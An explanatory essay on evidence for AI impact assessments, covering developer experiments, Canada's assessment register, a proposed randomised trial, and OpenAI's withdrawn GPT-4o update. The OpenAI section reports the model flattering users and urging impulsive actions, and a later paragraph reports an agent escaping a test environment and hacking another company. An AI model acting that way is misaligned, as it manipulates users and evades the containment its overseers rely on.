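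Abandonment is an incomplete measure of an assessment's success. Chappidi and Singh excluded cases where the organisation changed a system and kept using it. For example, HireVue removed facial analysis from its software for screening job applicants, which is the kind of change an assessment should produce. Abandoned systems can also return. Uber suspended its self-driving cars in Tempe, Arizona, and then resumed in Pittsburgh. The measure would also give a perfect score to a useless process that stopped every project, even though some abandoned systems would have done more good than harm.

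### An experiment with reluctant developers

After watching developers ignore their templates, Nahar and colleagues suspected that people had heard so often about biased courts and hiring software that they thought responsible AI was about somebody else's work. To make developers care, the researchers built a tool that uses a language model to write short stories about harm involving the developer's own system.

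In one example, a company uses AI to schedule lift repairs. The program keeps postponing maintenance on the accessible lift because hardly anybody uses it. The lift breaks down and traps David, the only employee who depends on it, for hours.

The tool writes stories for many combinations of harm and stakeholder, then rewrites them to be less predictable, more specific and more serious. It picks the two most severe stories. In a separate check of 240 stories, a language model rated 78% of these "sticky" stories as surprising, compared with 35% of stories from a single simple prompt. Slightly fewer of the sticky stories were relevant (89% against 98%), because some were too dramatic.

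Twenty-nine practitioners then took part in a test of the stories. The recruitment advertisements mentioned evaluating AI models in general, so as not to attract only people who already cared about ethics. Each participant filled in two sections of Microsoft's impact assessment form about a project of their own, the first without help. For the second, the researchers randomly gave each participant either two sticky stories or two ordinary ones of about the same length.

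| Average per person | Ordinary stories | Sticky stories |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes on the first section, without stories | 7.5 | 5.4 |
| Minutes on the second section, with stories | 8.3 | 16.6 |
| Harms listed in the first section | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| Harms listed in the second section | 1.3 | 2.3 |
| New categories of harm in the second section | 0.3 | 1.4 |

People who read sticky stories tripled the time they spent and found about one more harm each, while ordinary stories made almost no difference. Everybody began without stories, so practice or tiredness could have affected the second section, but it should have affected both groups equally. Comparing the two kinds of story is therefore more reliable than comparing stories with no stories.

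The extra minutes are weak evidence of better thinking, because participants could ask for more stories, and one spent 31 minutes working through five. Some of the extra harms may also have come straight from the stories. As with the brainstorming tools, nobody checked whether the harms were likely to happen.

Two months later, the researchers wrote to 25 participants to ask whether they had changed anything, and nine answered. The six who had read sticky stories described specific changes, such as recruiting a wider range of people for data collection, checking data for safety before training, and setting stricter standards for labels. Of the three who had read ordinary stories, one had changed nothing, one had a vague intention to make changes, and one had plans.

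This is some of the most direct evidence that an exercise of this kind changes what developers do, but it is weak. People who had acted had more reason to reply, and nobody inspected their products. Because a session takes only an hour, a company could repeat it with a few hundred developers and examine the code and data afterwards instead of relying on what they report.

### Canada's published assessments

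The Government of Canada's *Report on the third review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making* states that the purpose of Canada's assessment is to identify the mitigations needed to minimise risk to clients and federal institutions. Testing whether it succeeds would require comparing what happens to clients with and without those mitigations, but the research on completed assessments mostly examines the documents.

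*Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems* (2023) discusses an assessment of a tool that reads employee reviews. The team answered yes-or-no questions, such as whether the stakes were very high, with no room to explain. For mitigations, it only had to state whether it had documented processes for handling unexpected effects, not describe the design choices that might cause those effects. A team could therefore answer every question truthfully without learning what to change.

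Canada's immigration department uses a program to sort temporary visa applications by risk, which affects how staff process them. *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) compared the department's published assessment and a peer review by the National Research Council with applicants' discussions on Reddit.

The official documents emphasise transparency, safeguards and limited effects. On Reddit, applicants compared their cases to guess how the department makes its decisions. They also described how waiting without knowing when an answer would come affected their plans and families, a burden the assessment didn't adequately cover.

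People who post about a visa application probably had more trouble with it than most, and some of the waiting would have happened without the program. A program that speeds up easy cases might shorten the average wait. But applicants could have told the department about the problem before the department completed the form, and it could then have measured waiting times for each group the program sorted applications into.

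The assessments themselves appear to have improved. Canadian officials told the World Privacy Forum that early ones often came from IT departments, and that quality rises when lawyers and subject specialists take part, though these officials were judging a process they help to run. Kaye (2024), in *How Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment Process and Algorithm Has Evolved*, reports that the government has repeatedly re-evaluated and updated the process. Better-qualified people using better forms should find more problems, but departments may not fix them.

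### The ChatGPT update that OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it flattered users too much. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) acknowledges that the update also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. This could harm people who never used ChatGPT, such as the partner of a user it encouraged to act on a suspicion.

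OpenAI had reviewed the update before release in four main ways:

- Automated tests covered mathematics, coding, personality and general usefulness.
- Experienced staff talked to the model to see whether it behaved as intended.
- Safety tests mostly covered harm by malicious users, along with answers to questions about subjects such as suicide and health.
- A small number of ChatGPT users tried the update, and the company compared their ratings and behaviour with those of other users.

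The update did well in automated tests, and the users who tried it seemed to like it. Some staff said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, though they were more concerned about its tone than about flattery. None of the tests that OpenAI required before a launch measured excessive agreement, although people at the company had been discussing the risk for some time and were researching related problems.

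Managers had to choose between the favourable numbers and the testers' unease, and they chose the numbers. OpenAI now calls this "the wrong call".

The user trial was a poor test for flattery. The update added training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI thinks this and other changes together weakened the training signal that had kept flattery in check. Because the trial also measured users' approval, it could make the flattery look like an improvement.

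The release finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the effect. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. Monitoring caught the problem quickly, but only after the update had reached the public.

OpenAI said it would add tests for excessive agreement to its review, give more weight to testers' impressions, and sometimes let volunteers try a model before launch. Most importantly, it promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour, including its personality, as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the only evidence is a proxy measure or a tester's judgement and the user trials look good. That rule would have given more weight to the testers' concerns in April.

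This is evidence that a public failure can change a company's review process. It is weaker evidence that the new process works, because OpenAI wrote both the account and the promises, and outsiders can't see how many later launches OpenAI has delayed for similar reasons.

Testing can also cause harm. In November 2026, California sued OpenAI over an AI agent that escaped from a test environment and hacked another company, Hugging Face. The state alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*).

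### The dispute over self-assessment

Critics object that the people who assess a system are usually the people who want to launch it. In Canada, project teams rate their own systems, as the team behind the government's hiring pilot did. At OpenAI, managers decided whether their testers' doubts should delay the company's product. Even an honest team that believes in its system will tend to resolve doubtful points in the system's favour.

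Someone other than the developer can rate the risks. The Ada Lovelace Institute contrasts Canada's approach with an assessment process for Britain's National Health Service, in which a panel of patients, doctors and nurses helps to decide which risks matter most. The panel has less to gain from a launch, but it has to rely on the developer for information about the system.

Secrecy makes self-assessment worse because outsiders can't correct an assessment they haven't seen, but publication alone doesn't solve the problem. In *Bureaucratic Silences*, Das and colleagues warn that Canada's register could become a "performative compliance exercise" that lets people see the systems but not challenge them. Nearly a quarter of its entries don't specify what data the system uses, and few explain how staff learn to recognise the system's mistakes. A rejected applicant who found the ranking program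 in such a register would learn that it exists, but probably not how to contest her ranking.

The most damaging criticism is that an assessment written after a team has decided to launch can only justify that decision. The team that completed its templates to satisfy clients did so after deciding to launch. Chappidi and Singh add that very few tools for responsible development present abandoning a project as an acceptable result. A team will probably not recommend abandoning a project if the form has no place for that answer.

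Defenders of assessments reply that even an imperfect one can give early warning. This is plausible, because some harms are easy to see once somebody looks for them, and the reluctant developers found more when they spent longer looking. But OpenAI launched despite having a warning of sorts. A warning is useful only if it arrives while the team can still change the design and reaches someone who can delay the launch.

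A stronger defence of assessments is that they create records. Outsiders could find the contradictions in the hiring pilot's form because the government had published it. Das, Ahmed and colleagues could compare the immigration department's statements with applicants' experiences because those statements were also public. A company that never writes down what it expected can later say that nobody could have foreseen the harm. That is harder to claim in November if the provider of the ranking program recorded in March that the program might miss older applicants.

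This benefit also creates a perverse incentive, because a lawyer may advise the company not to write down anything a court could read. A legal duty to assess reduces that incentive, especially if leaving out an obvious harm is itself an offence.

Environmental impact assessment shows how a duty to keep records can give outsiders some power. Federal agencies in the United States have had to study the environmental effects of major projects since 1970. In 1989 the Supreme Court held that the law requires them to examine the harm but not to choose the least harmful option. An agency can therefore predict serious damage and still go ahead. But people can sue if the study is inadequate, and courts have halted projects until the agency fixed the study. The threat of delay gives an agency a reason to look for problems early.

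Even with this long record, it is hard to tell whether assessments reduce harm. The United States passed major laws on air and water pollution in the same few years, so cleaner rivers after 1970 can't be credited to assessments alone.

On balance, the critics are right about how assessments often work now, but a government or company could change most of what they object to. Either could appoint outside assessors, publish the results and refuse to fund development until the assessment is complete. Those changes would take time and money, so it matters whether they would protect anybody.

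### A study that could settle it

The best test would be a randomised trial. A large company or government would randomly assign each of its teams to either its ordinary review or a full impact assessment, starting when a project is still an idea. Outside assessors would carry out the full assessments and could delay or stop a project. The trial would randomise teams rather than projects because a developer who learned to look for harms on one project would keep doing so on the next.

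The researchers would record each team's plan before the assessment so they could later identify real changes to the design and the reasons for them. A year after launch, people who didn't know which review a system had gone through would measure harm the same way for both groups. They couldn't rely on complaints, because an assessment might lead a team to add a complaints address, and the safer system would then appear to cause more harm. For hiring software, they could count the qualified people in a random sample of low-ranked applications.

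They would also have to count every project that entered the trial, including those that never launched. Suppose each group starts with 100 projects:

| | Ordinary review | Full assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Projects proposed | 100 | 100 |
| Projects launched | 95 | 80 |
| Launched projects that cause serious harm | 19 | 12 |
| Share of launched projects that cause serious harm | 20% | 15% |

The assessment reduced the number of harmful projects by 37%, from 19 to 12, partly by stopping some of them. If the researchers compared only launched systems, it would seem to reduce serious harm by a quarter. The assessment may also have stopped useful projects, so the researchers would need to estimate what the 15 additional cancelled projects would have achieved, as well as the losses caused by the delays.

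The main difficulty with a trial is the number of projects it needs. If 20% of projects cause serious harm and assessments halve that, a trial needs about 200 projects in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The two groups together would need roughly as many systems as Canada's register contains. If only 2% of projects cause serious harm, the trial needs about 2,300 in each group. Several governments or companies could combine their projects to study common harms such as unfair rankings, but a trial of any realistic size would reveal little about rare disasters.

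A cheaper study could use Canada's scoring system. A project that scores just above 50% has to leave the final decision to a person, while one just below may let software decide alone. Projects near the cutoff should otherwise be similar, so a difference in how their clients fare would suggest that the extra safeguards matter. The comparison fails if teams adjust their answers to stay below the cutoff, although researchers could check for a cluster of scores there. It would also test only the safeguards that depend on the score, not the effect of completing the form, since every project would have completed it.

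A single company could run a smaller experiment by randomly choosing half of its new projects to assess before anyone writes code. It would assess the other half just before launch, which is when many teams do it anyway. Every project would still get an assessment, so nobody would lose a protection they have now. Comparing the two halves would show whether early assessments lead to more design changes and, with enough projects, whether they reduce the number of people harmed.
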